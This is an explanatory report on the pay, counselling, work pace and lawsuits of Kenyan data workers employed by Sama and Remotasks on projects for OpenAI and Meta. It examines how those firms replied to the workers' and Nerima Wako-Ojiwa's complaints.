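# How OpenAI, Meta, Sama and Scale AI answered Nerima Wako-Ojiwa and Kenya's AI data workers

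## The complaints and the firms' first replies

Data workers label, sort and check the material that companies use to train and test AI systems. Kenya is one of the main centres for this work. In November 2024 the American television programme 60 Minutes aired a report in which Kenyan data workers and a civil rights activist, Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, said that American firms underpay and mistreat them. The complaints concerned OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, which owns Facebook; Sama, a Californian company that hired Kenyan staff to do work for OpenAI and Meta; and Scale AI, which ran a website called Remotasks. All four replied to the programme in some form. Sama has since begun to liquidate, blaming lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

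Wako-Ojiwa is executive director of Siasa Place, a Kenyan youth organisation founded in 2015. According to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Nerima Wako*, the organisation supports digital workers and policymakers who want to reform Kenya's labour laws. She also sits on the board of the Kenya Human Rights Commission.

The 60 Minutes report first aired on CBS on 24 November 2024, and the network lists a repeat on 29 June 2025. The correspondent, Lesley Stahl, interviewed Wako-Ojiwa, three people who had worked for Sama and five who had worked through Remotasks. Stahl called data workers "humans in the loop", meaning people whose judgements train or correct an AI system. Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, gives the exact wording of the interviews. CBS News' written version, *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, adds a few details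 that Stahl left out on air.

### Who hired whom

Naftali Wambalo, Nathan Nkunzimana and Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan worked on Meta and OpenAI projects, but their employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm that employs workers to do tasks for client companies. The client pays an outsourcing firm a billing rate, which is an hourly price for each worker. The firm recruits the staff, pays their wages and arranges whatever counselling they get. CBS News reported that Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya.

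60 Minutes obtained documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers said they received about $2 before tax. The Kenyan news site Citizen Digital then wrongly reported, in *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*, that the workers themselves were supposed to get $12.50 under the deal. That figure was Sama's price to OpenAI. The $12.50 and the $2 may not belong to the same job, because Stahl did not say which of the three workers had worked on OpenAI's project.

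Remotasks was a click-work platform, a website where people earn money per task without being employees. Ephantus Kanyugi, Joan Kinyua, Joy Minayo, Michael Geoffrey Asia and Duncan Koech each opened an account, picked tasks and did them remotely. If the company closed an account, the worker lost access to new tasks and, the workers said, sometimes to money they had already earned.

Both arrangements are common in Kenya. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* mentions the outsourcing firm CloudFactory alongside Remotasks, and describes a market so crowded that people struggle to find work. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, describes both outsourcing firms and platforms as intermediaries between Meta and the people who do its data work. The chain often crosses several borders. The African Content Moderators Union and a Swiss nonprofit, Personaldata.io,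 mapped data flowing out of 39 African countries to subcontractors and on to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Most of the subcontractors were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four were in Africa, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

These arrangements affect who has to answer a complaint. An employee of Sama can invoke Kenya's Employment Act of 2007, which covers redundancy (dismissal because the job has ended). Someone with a Remotasks account would first have to show that they had an employer. A client company can refer questions about its projects to the contractor, as OpenAI did before the broadcast. Its spokesperson told TIME magazine that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health support, according to the Nairobi journalist Justus Kiprono.

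### Labelling and moderation

The workers' complaints cover two kinds of task, data labelling and content moderation. Data labellers attach descriptions to images, videos or text so that a computer program can learn from the examples. Wambalo drew boxes around objects in pictures of houses and marked them as televisions or microwaves. On another project he sorted faces by skin colour and race. Other labellers tag pedestrians for self-driving cars or circle abnormalities on X-rays. Content moderators review posts on a social network and remove those that break its rules.

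Labelling and moderation overlap when a company wants software to do some of the moderating. Before a program can learn to recognise violent posts, someone has to look at examples and label them. Wambalo also did this work. He told Stahl that for eight hours a day, forty hours a week, he looked at killings, suicides, child abuse and sex with animals so that an AI system could learn to filter out such material. He was labelling data, but he saw the same kind of material as a moderator, and by 2025 he was speaking publicly as a representative of content moderators. Berhane Gebrekidan said that she had expected to translate but instead reviewed footage of dismembered bodies and victims of drone attacks. CBS did not say which of these assignments came from Meta and which from OpenAI.

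Sama treated content moderation and data labelling as separate lines of business. Bizcommunity reported that when Sama gave up content moderation, it planned to keep labelling data for Meta. So when Stahl told viewers that Sama had "terminated those projects", she was describing an exit from the harmful material, not from data work or from Meta.

Complaints about psychological harm come from workers who handled disturbing content, whatever their job was called. Low pay, tight deadlines and short contracts can trouble workers who label objects such as microwaves just as much.

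### What the workers said

The former Sama employees had several grievances besides the $2 wage. They said they often had only seconds to choose a complicated label, and Berhane Gebrekidan had seen colleagues lose their jobs for complaining. Sama hired per project and, by their account, pushed them to finish sooner than the client required. If they finished a six-month project in three months, they weren't paid for the other three. Their reward for working fast was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken. They also said that job advertisements had tricked them, and Stahl showed one for a call centre agent who would resolve inquiries "empathetically". They called the counselling woefully inadequate. Nearly 200 workers, including these three, were by then suing Sama and Meta over psychiatric harm.

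The Remotasks workers complained mainly about not getting paid. Kanyugi said the company would close a worker's account the day before payday and tell the worker they had violated a policy. The workers said they had no way to appeal or even to complain.

### What Wako-Ojiwa said

Wako-Ojiwa's claims were about the industry as a whole. In her best-known remark, early in the interview, she said, "Honestly, it's like modern day slavery because it's cheap labor." She based the comparison on low pay and did not say that anyone was forced to do the work. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that rates employers, notes that workers at outsourcing companies in Kenya, including Sama, have alleged conditions associated with risks of forced labour and human trafficking. Those allegations are much more serious than hers, and a firm could answer either set of claims without answering the other.

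Wako-Ojiwa said average pay was $1.50 to $2 an hour, which she called "peanuts". She said companies can offer whatever pay and conditions they like and still find workers because the workforce is "so large and desperate". Stahl said youth unemployment in Kenya was as high as 67%.

The origin of the phrase "AI sweatshops" is less certain. Stahl said on air that Wako-Ojiwa calls the workplaces AI sweatshops, "with computers instead of sewing machines", but the broadcast did not show Wako-Ojiwa using the words. Citizen Digital later reported the phrase as her description of Sama in particular, though Stahl had not applied it to Sama specifically.

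Wako-Ojiwa said she had seen contracts that lasted a month, a week or only some days, "which is ridiculous". She did not say whose contracts they were. The Sama workers described projects that were supposed to last for months, so the days-long contracts may well have come from other companies.

She also accused American companies of a double standard, saying "it's something that they wouldn't do at home so why do it here?" She did not compare Kenya's data workers with those in the United States, so the claim is hard to test. She said Kenya's labour law was about 20 years old and "doesn't touch on digital labor". The Employment Act was 17 years old at the time. In CBS News' *How Kenya became the "Silicon Savannah"*, Meg Whitman, then the American ambassador to Kenya and a former head of eBay and Hewlett-Packard, also told 60 Minutes that the country needed to update its labour laws.

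Finally, she said that new laws in one country would not be enough, because when Kenyans push for protections, many of the companies "shut down and they move to a neighboring country". Remotasks had closed in Kenya that March, as workers began to complain in public. A few weeks after the broadcast, Kenya's president, William Ruto, told a town hall meeting that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were giving it trouble, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025). Ruto drew the opposite conclusion from hers and promised a law to stop anyone taking such companies to court.

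Wako-Ojiwa never named a company in anything CBS broadcast. The closest she came was answering yes when Stahl suggested that the outsourcing firms protect "the Facebooks" from having their names associated with the work.

She was more specific in an undated essay for the magazine Ding, where she criticised the "irregular hiring and termination activities" of Facebook, Remotasks and the delivery company Jumia Food, though she did not describe any case. The essay presents a Siasa Place study of young people in four Kenyan cities. In the study, 92% of participants agreed that digitalisation had created more opportunities for work, but only 39% had looked into digital jobs. They worried about companies that closed abruptly or ended contracts without due procedure. Her main recommendation was that the law should recognise digital work as employment. She also wanted the state to enforce conditions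 on outsourcing firms and technology companies that enter Kenya. These criticisms do not amount to opposition to the industry. She told Stahl that Kenyans are so concerned with creating opportunities that "we're not asking are they good opportunities".

In January 2025 Wako-Ojiwa returned to Meta and Sama in *Meta Discards Fact-Checking* (Orembo and Wako, 2025), an article mostly about misinformation. It noted the accusation that Sama had exposed workers to deeply disturbing content without adequate mental health support, and criticised Ruto's promise of immunity. That June, in *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* (Hendrix, 2025), she told the editor of Tech Policy Press that many workers had been blacklisted, and that some had gone back to "these abusive companies" because they could use their skills nowhere else. She also complained that the workers'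 court cases had dragged on for more than two years. Kiprono adds that Wako-Ojiwa was helping former Sama employees press the government for support in seeking compensation, which CBS did not mention.

Wako-Ojiwa has close ties to the workers. In August 2025, Wambalo and Kinyua spoke to journalists at Siasa Place against the bill that Ruto had promised. She therefore knows the workers' situation well, but her account and theirs should probably not be treated as independent evidence.

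### What the firms replied

Sama and Scale AI would not give 60 Minutes on-camera interviews, though only CBS News' written version mentions Scale AI's refusal. The broadcast included a few short statements from the firms, most of them paraphrased by Stahl.

| Complaint | Who made it | Reply as broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of about $2 an hour | Wako-Ojiwa, Sama workers | Sama: a fair wage for the region. Meta and OpenAI: committed to fair wages |
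| Pressure to finish faster than projects required | Sama workers | Sama: denied |
| Harmful content and inadequate counselling | Sama workers | Sama: "fully licensed professionals" provided counselling. Meta and OpenAI: committed to safe conditions and access to counselling |
| Closed accounts and unpaid work | Remotasks workers | Scale AI: it paid for any work "in line with our community guidelines" |
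| Misleading job advertisements | Sama workers | None |
| Dismissal for complaining | Sama workers | None |
| Contracts of days or weeks | Wako-Ojiwa | None |
| Conduct the firms would avoid at home | Wako-Ojiwa | None |
| Companies that leave when workers gain protection | Wako-Ojiwa | None |

Sama made the only flat denial in the table, about the pace of work. It did not dispute the $2 wage but called it fair, which could mean anything from the legal minimum to a living wage, enough for a worker and dependants to have a basic but decent life. Its answer on counselling was about the counsellors' licences, but the workers had complained that the help was not good enough and had asked for psychiatrists and trauma specialists.

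The workers said that Scale AI accused them of breaking its rules just before it owed them money. The company replied that it paid for all work that followed the rules, which leaves open whether those accusations were true.

Meta and OpenAI gave only a general assurance, which Stahl reported in a single sentence for both companies. A company can be committed to fair wages while its contractor pays poor ones, so the assurance neither confirms nor contradicts anything the workers said. Citizen Digital reported that Meta and OpenAI had "denied the claims". The assurance CBS aired did not deny them, though the companies may have told CBS more than it aired.

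The firms' broadcast statements touched on only one of the claims Wako-Ojiwa made on air, the one about pay, which the Sama workers had also made. None of the four companies appears to have replied to her by name, then or since.

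## Pay: was it a fair wage for the region?

Sama told 60 Minutes that about $2 an hour was a fair wage for the region. Whether that is true depends partly on what the workers earned, but mostly on what their pay is compared with.

### Where the $12.50 went

The workers reported earning $2 an hour, which is 16% of the $12.50 that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama. The two figures may come from different jobs, but a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), had already found a similar gap within a single OpenAI project. The investigation drew on contracts, payslips and interviews with four people who had worked on that project.

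The project ran from November 2021 to March 2022. About three dozen people labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were agents, the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the text was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Altogether, an agent took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour. When the project ended, most of the staff moved to other work at Sama and lost the $70 bonus, so ordinary labelling paid less.

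Sama gave Perrigo a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top. The bottom of that range is only two cents above the most Perrigo thought an agent could make.

Sama said the $12.50 covered "all costs", including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. That is reasonable, because no outsourcing firm can pass its whole price on to the labellers. But Sama did not give a breakdown, and staff costs alone seem unlikely to account for the difference between that price and the labellers' pay. Even if every labeller had their own full-time supervisor, with the labeller paid the bottom of Sama's stated range and the supervisor the top, their combined take-home pay would be $5.20 an hour, or 42% of what OpenAI paid. In practice one supervisor would look after several labellers, so the workers' share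 was probably smaller. The rest had to cover tax, benefits, offices, computers and counselling, and how much of it was profit is unknown.

OpenAI referred the question of pay to Sama and added that it had not set any productivity targets. Sama set the wages, but OpenAI agreed to a price that would have allowed higher ones, and a client can make a minimum wage a condition of the contract. Both OpenAI and Meta say they impose conditions on pay. Facebook told Perrigo that it requires its contractors to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support", and in October 2025 OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it has strict rules on fair compensation and acts against subcontractors who break them. Neither company named an amount, so it's impossible to say whether $2 an hour met their rules.

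### Fair compared with what?

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so the legal benchmark can vary. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time of the OpenAI project. Appen, another data company with workers in Kenya, cited a much lower statutory minimum in a statement for 7 News' *Australia* (2025) and said its base rate in the country was $2 an hour. Some other data work in Nairobi pays far less. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya using WhatsApp and mobile*, Chinese companies pay as little as 700 shillings for shifts of up to 12 hours.

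The wages look low compared with what clients pay and with pay in richer countries. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour, according to the AFP report carried by CTV News. That is more than the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama to cover the worker, the supervisor and the office together.

| Yardstick | Hourly rate | $2 as a share of it |
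|---|---|---|
| Lowest reported pay from Chinese AI firms, for a 12-hour shift | $0.45 | 440% |
| Kenya's statutory minimum, as cited by Appen in 2025 | $0.73 | 270% |
| Minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, around 2022 | $1.52 | 130% |
| Appen's base rate in Kenya | $2.00 | 100% |
| OpenAI's price to Sama | $12.50 | 16% |
| Anthropic's minimum for labellers | $16.00 | 13% |
| Wambalo's example of American pay | $30.00 | 7% |

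The top half of the table supports Sama. Two dollars is above both legal minimums and matches what at least one competitor offers. The agents on the OpenAI project took home less than the $1.52 minimum for receptionists, but that figure is after tax. A minimum wage is normally before tax, so their gross pay may not have been below it.

Wambalo, the former Sama worker, rejects comparing pay with local wages. In Rev's transcript he objects to companies reasoning that a job worth $30 in the United States is worth $2 in Kenya, and says, "That idea has to end." His $30 was an illustration, and it looks high for drawing boxes around microwaves, since Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier lists $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology and computer coding. But his objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. A labelled image is worth the same to OpenAI or Meta wherever someone labels it,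 and Wambalo thinks pay should reflect that.

The usual defence of regional pricing is that living costs are lower in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and that companies would have less reason to hire Kenyans if they had to pay American wages. This is a decent argument for paying less than $30, but it does not establish how much less. Comparing Sama's pay with the going rate in Nairobi does not answer Wako-Ojiwa's charge of "cheap labor" either, because she was saying that desperation for work keeps that rate low. A proper test of Sama's claim would also consider how workers would have fared without Sama and whether they could live on what it paid.

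### The Nairobi trial

A randomised trial provides unusually good evidence of how workers would have fared without Sama. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) studied 1,115 applicants to Sama's free training course, which taught basic digital skills in five-hour classes over ten days. The applicants were low-income people aged 18 to 35 who had finished secondary school, and about 60% were unemployed. The researchers randomly chose 286 applicants to be offered the training alone and 548 to be offered the training plus a referral for a job at Sama. The other 281 got neither.

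About two and a half years later, people in the referral group were earning 4,973 shillings a month more than the control group, whose average was 13,440. The gain was 37% overall, 60% for women and 26% for men. The referral group also had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower and about 7,700 shillings more in savings. These averages include everyone offered a referral, but only about half ever worked at Sama, so the benefit to those who did was larger.

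Training alone did not significantly raise average earnings. After 16 months, the training-only group earned less than the control group on one measure. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course raised people's hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one, and that some stayed unemployed while they waited. The men later recovered by taking work in other industries, but the women, if anything, were still behind. So the benefit came from the job, and Sama can fairly claim that its jobs left poor young people better off than they would otherwise have been.

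The trial is stronger evidence in Sama's favour than most employers could produce, but it doesn't show that the wage was fair. It compares Sama with the applicants' other options, which for many meant no job. Much of the 37% gain in earnings also came from longer hours. The referral group averaged 33 hours a week, against 27 in the control group, and dividing average earnings by average hours suggests that they earned only about 12% more per hour. A 37% increase on a very low income can still leave too little to feed a family, and the trial did not measure whether the pay was enough for that. The last interviews took place in 2020, before the OpenAI project.

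In a statement on its website, Sama (2022) cites the trial and adds that people who joined in 2022 saw their earnings rise 2.2 times on average. This is much weaker evidence than the 37% figure, because young people looking for work tend to earn more once they find some. In the trial's control group, which had no help from Sama, average earnings rose more than three and a half times, from 3,686 shillings a month to 13,440.

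### Could workers live on it?

Fairwork has audited Sama twice. It gives companies up to ten points, two for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company earns the first pay point if everyone gets at least the legal minimum for all hours worked, and the second if everyone gets a living wage. Fairwork awards a point only when it has evidence that the company meets the standard, so a missing point does not prove a violation.

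Sama asked for the first audit and gave the researchers access. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) visited two of Sama's centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, and conducted 46 interviews for *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*. They met some workers through the company and others without its knowledge. Sama did not fund the study and had no veto over the findings.

At first Sama appeared to meet none of the standards. It had promised its whole workforce a living wage but treated this as a guideline, and actual pay could be substantially lower. Some people had to work unpaid overtime to meet their targets, and one reported weeks of 60 hours or more, above the Kenyan maximum of 58. Cant and colleagues gave Sama these results in August 2023, and it responded with 24 changes. It agreed to stop unpaid overtime and to raise every basic salary to a living wage from 1 September, which meant increases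 of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers. Its final score was 5 out of 10, including both points for pay.

Sama agreed to take part in the second audit but refused access to its sites and would not allow a company-wide survey. Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current and recent workers, whom it found through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and social media. People who answer a call from a union may well be unhappier than their colleagues, and Sama could have corrected for this by allowing the survey. Fairwork does not present its interviewees as a representative sample.

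In 2025 Fairwork gave Sama 3 out of 10. The drop does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023 and now wanted to see them carried out. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises. Fairwork found that workers earned more than the legal minimum and were paid on time, but it withdrew the point it had given Sama for paying a living wage.

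Sama and Fairwork disagree about how Sama counted food costs. Sama says it follows the Anker method, a standard way of estimating a living wage. The method adds up a typical family's costs in a given place, including food and housing, and calculates how much each earner must take home to cover them. Fairwork found that Sama left dependants out of the food costs, so a worker with two children would be budgeted food for only one person. Since food is usually the largest expense for a poor household, this makes the living wage look considerably lower than it is.

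In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by just over 2%, from 30,120 shillings to 30,805, or about $238. Assuming a 45-hour week, the standard limit Sama adopted in 2023, the new minimum is 158 shillings or $1.22 an hour, based on 195 hours in an average month. On a 40-hour week it would be about $1.38. Many people at Sama presumably earn more, but its lowest rate was still well short of the $2 that it defended on television. Fairwork says the minimum is also below independent living wage estimates that count dependants, though it does not say by how much.

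These figures also make it hard to believe Sama's statement that it consistently paid content moderators twice the living wage. TIME reported that moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama says it capped their week at 37.4 hours, so the lowest paid would have made about $243 a month. If that was twice the living wage, the living wage was about $122. Yet in 2025 Sama set its lowest salary, which it calls a living wage, at almost double the $122, although prices in Kenya had risen by less than that in the meantime.

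Unpaid hours reduce the real wage further. Workers told Fairwork that they sometimes had to meet targets, correct tasks, and attend meetings and wellness sessions outside their paid hours. Someone on the lowest salary who worked five such hours a week would earn about $1.10 an hour. In response, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as paid working time, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum wage point. The new policy may not end unpaid work, because Sama also promised in 2023 to end unpaid overtime, and earned a point for it, but workers were still describing the same problem two years later.

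The interviews suggest that many workers were struggling. Some said they lived "hand to mouth" and relied on loans. One man, whom Fairwork calls Michael, had recently received a raise but still had to borrow. Berhane Gebrekidan had also told 60 Minutes that she lived from paycheck to paycheck and had saved nothing. In the Nairobi trial, people referred to Sama saved more than the control group, which is consistent with these accounts because a job can improve someone's finances and still not pay enough to live on.

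A 2026 survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, not limited to Sama, also found that legal pay was often not sufficient pay. WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi workers' group, reported that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs. But only about two in ten men, and none of the women, reached the "Living Tariff", a benchmark that includes living costs and self-employed workers' expenses, such as internet access. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, so the percentages are rough.

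Sama's claim that it paid a fair wage mostly holds up if "fair" means legal or better than the alternatives, but the best available evidence is against it if "fair" means enough to support a family.

### Remotasks and the missing payments

Remotasks workers said that Scale AI closed their accounts just before payday and did not pay them. Scale AI told 60 Minutes that it had paid for all work within its guidelines.

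Scale AI told AFP in 2025 that it had paid workers for all completed tasks and closed accounts for breaches of its rules, according to the AFP report on CTV News. It acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya. The Data Labelers Association, whose vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, is a former Remotasks worker, was considering legal action over money that it said Remotasks still owed when the platform cut off access in March 2024.

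"All completed tasks" is a broader claim than the one Scale AI made in 2024. Taken literally, it would include tasks by people the company later accused of breaking the rules, and those are the people who say they lost their money. Rule-breaking also doesn't explain well why Remotasks locked out all of its Kenyan workers in March 2024, as CBS News reported, because they cannot all have violated a policy at once. It may explain some of the earlier closures, but checking that would require the payment records and the evidence behind each accusation, and Scale AI has offered neither in its public replies. The workers' accounts are consistent with one another, but they don't show how many people lost money or how much.

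The rates themselves are also disputed. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in each country where it operates. The same CTV News report put Remotasks' pay at around one US cent for tasks that could take several hours. The two claims cannot both be true of the same task, because at one cent each, a worker would have to finish a task every 49 seconds to earn even the $0.73 an hour that Appen gives as Kenya's minimum. One cent may have been the rate for very small tasks, or an extreme case, but Scale AI did not address the figure in its published reply.

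A promise about hourly pay is hard to check when a company pays by the task, because someone has to decide how long each task should take. Appen had the same problem and could not explain to 7 News how it guaranteed its $2 an hour. Workers also spend time looking for tasks and taking unpaid tests. A separate study, Fairwork (2023), scored 15 platforms, including Scale AI's, and gave none more than 5 out of 10. The 752 workers it surveyed in 94 countries spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities and averaged $2.15 an hour, according to a summary by Outsource Accelerator. If workers in Kenya spent the same share of their time unpaid, a platform that paid exactly the minimum wage for the hours it counted would pay about a quarter less than the minimum for all the hours they worked.

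## Working conditions, counselling and who is responsible

Besides pay, the workers complained of psychological harm and inadequate counselling. Sama, OpenAI and Meta replied that support was available, and OpenAI and Meta also argued that the workers were Sama's responsibility.

### What support the workers had

Sama told 60 Minutes that "fully licensed professionals" provided its counselling. In January 2023, it had told Perrigo that staff on the OpenAI project could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

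The four workers Perrigo interviewed agreed that they had a right to counselling, but said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to produce more. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions incorrect. Both sides may be telling the truth, since a company can officially offer individual counselling and still make it hard to get. Four people are a small part of a team of about three dozen, but the former Sama workers on 60 Minutes made much the same complaint.

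Workers had reasons to distrust the counsellors, though none of the published complaints shows that the counsellors lacked licences. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, quotes a woman she calls Grace, who trained Meta's AI systems at Sama until April 2026. Grace said the on-site counsellors spent their lunch breaks with top management. A worker who suspected the counsellors of repeating what they were told would probably say less, though the lunches don't prove that they did. Getting help elsewhere was also difficult. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, reports that many moderators had signed confidentiality agreements and so could not explain to a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Their medical cover was about 50,000 shillings ($390) each.

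OpenAI told Perrigo its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them opt out of any work without penalty. OpenAI did not vouch for these claims or mention having checked them.

The right to opt out matters most, because people who can refuse distressing tasks depend less on counselling afterwards. But the OpenAI labellers lost their monthly bonus for explicit text when the project ended and they moved to other work, so they would probably also have lost it if they had permanently refused such tasks.

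Facebook moderators could find it hard to get even a short break. Hellerstein (2023) interviewed an Ethiopian moderator, given the pseudonym Wabe, for *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. In January 2022, Wabe opened a video of a massacre in his home country and recognised friends among the victims. He asked his supervisor for five minutes, and she refused. He walked out anyway and cried for 20 minutes. He kept his job and felt unable to leave it because he had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia and could not go back.

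Meta told CNN that its contracts with outsourcing firms set out what it expects on counselling, training and pay (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Meta also said that moderators can make graphic content appear blurred or in black and white. This probably helps, but moderators will sometimes need to see a video clearly to decide whether it breaks the rules.

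Wako-Ojiwa accused American companies of a double standard, but moderators in the United States also had grievances. Facebook settled with them in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. The Kenyan moderators may still have had worse support than the American ones. Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that one of the lawsuits against Meta in effect asks for the same mental health support that Facebook offers in other countries.

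### How fast they had to work

Sama denied to 60 Minutes that it pushed workers to finish faster than its clients required. It told Perrigo that it asked workers on the OpenAI project to label 70 passages of text in a nine-hour shift, but three workers said they had to label between 150 and 250. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

Sama's figure allows nearly eight minutes for each passage, while the workers' figures allow between two and four. At 250 passages a shift, someone reading a 1,000-word passage at a normal speed would not finish it in the time allowed, and would have to hurry through shorter ones to catch up.

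If OpenAI set no productivity targets, as it said, Sama chose the pace on that project, whichever number is right. OpenAI paid by the hour, so Sama had little obvious reason to rush the work, though it may still have wanted to impress the client or free its staff for other projects.

Facebook moderators had a time limit for judging each item. Wabe had 60 to 70 seconds. Odongo, citing court filings, reports that the limit was 70 seconds at first and later 50. In that time a moderator had to review the post, find any violation, make a decision and apply a label. Over eight hours without a pause, the cut from 70 seconds to 50 would raise the number of items from about 410 to 576.

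It is not clear who shortened the limit. If Meta did, Sama's denial could be true, but Meta would share responsibility for the pace. Meta probably knew how fast people were working. Grace, who did AI training rather than moderation, said that Meta's software tracked her productivity and her bathroom breaks.

The moderators' account of their hours also conflicts with Sama's statement that it capped their work at 37.4 hours a week. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, they told a psychiatrist that they had to review graphic content for eight hours straight, and for up to ten on some days.

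### The psychiatric reports

That psychiatrist was Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. On 4 December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed his reports in their case against Meta and Sama. Stockwell reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for an assessment and that Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which flashbacks, nightmares and fear persist long after a distressing experience.

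That is about 117 people. The widely repeated figure of more than 140 includes everyone he diagnosed with PTSD or another mental health condition, not only those with severe PTSD.

Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause. At least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills, according to Odongo. Four had developed a fear of patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies. In an affidavit quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

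The reports cannot show how common PTSD was among all of Sama's moderators. Everyone Kanyanya examined was seeking compensation, and people whose job made them ill are more likely to sue over it. But this bias is unlikely to account for the whole result. Even if none of the 41 claimants he did not examine had severe PTSD, 63% of all the claimants did. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, says Sama had 260 moderators in Nairobi when it dismissed them in 2023. If those 260 included all the claimants and nobody else had severe PTSD, the rate would still be 45%.

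The cause is harder to establish, because Kanyanya had no comparison group. Many moderators were migrants or refugees, and some, like Wabe, had been through terrible things before they joined Sama. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and many had lost their work permits. But some symptoms, such as the fear of holes, closely match what they saw at work. Martha Dark, Foxglove's co-executive director, went further than the evidence when she said the work gives lifelong PTSD to "almost everyone who moderates it".

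If the diagnoses are right, the support was not enough, whatever the counsellors' qualifications. Better counselling might not have been enough either, given how much of this material the moderators had to watch. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the lawsuit, and Sama did not respond to CNN.

### "Not the employer"

The court has yet to rule on the medical evidence, because much of the argument so far has been about whether the moderators can sue Meta at all. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta's lawyers mainly argued that Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court has no jurisdiction over a company that isn't based in Kenya, and that Meta did not employ the moderators.

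If Meta loses on jurisdiction, the case can go ahead, but to hold Meta liable, the moderators still have to prove that it owed them legal duties, broke them and caused harm.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued first, in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, poor mental health support, union busting and, like the workers on 60 Minutes, misleading job advertisements. Sama called the allegations inaccurate and disappointing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A month after he sued, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from talking publicly about the case.

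The larger group of about 185 moderators sued in March 2023, as Sama was ending its moderation work. They alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama. After the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta in 2024, the moderators amended their petition and added the psychiatric evidence.

| Date | Case | Decision | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
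| February 2023 | Motaung | Judge refused to remove Meta from the case | Jurisdiction |
| April 2023 | 185 moderators | Judge ruled that the court could hear the dismissal claims | Jurisdiction |
| June 2023 | 185 moderators | Judge called Meta the "true employer" and ordered psychiatric care | Temporary orders |
| December 2023 | 185 moderators | Judge refused to hold Meta in contempt | Enforcement |
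| January 2024 | Motaung | Judge let Motaung serve court papers on Meta abroad | Procedure |
| September 2024 | Both | Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals | Jurisdiction |

None of these decisions found Meta or Sama liable, though the June 2023 ruling came closest. According to Nothias, the judge held that Meta was the "true employer" partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software. He also ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Facebook to provide them with medical, psychiatric and psychological care. But these were interim orders, meant to protect the moderators until a trial, and the trial judge could still decide that Meta was not their employer.

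Meta and the moderators then tried mediation, which failed in October 2023. The moderators' lawyers accused Meta of stalling and of ignoring requests for compensation and mental health services.

Whether Meta counts as the moderators' employer probably depends on how much control it had. Sama hired and supervised the moderators, and a client doesn't normally become an employer just by buying a service. But the moderators applied Meta's rules in Meta's software. Meta says its contracts cover counselling, training and pay, but this may not help its case, because it suggests that Meta had influence over the conditions it attributes to Sama.

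Meta could also bear moral responsibility without being the legal employer. Margarida Silva, a researcher at SOMO, told Arends that big technology companies create the demand for this work and could use their power to secure good conditions.

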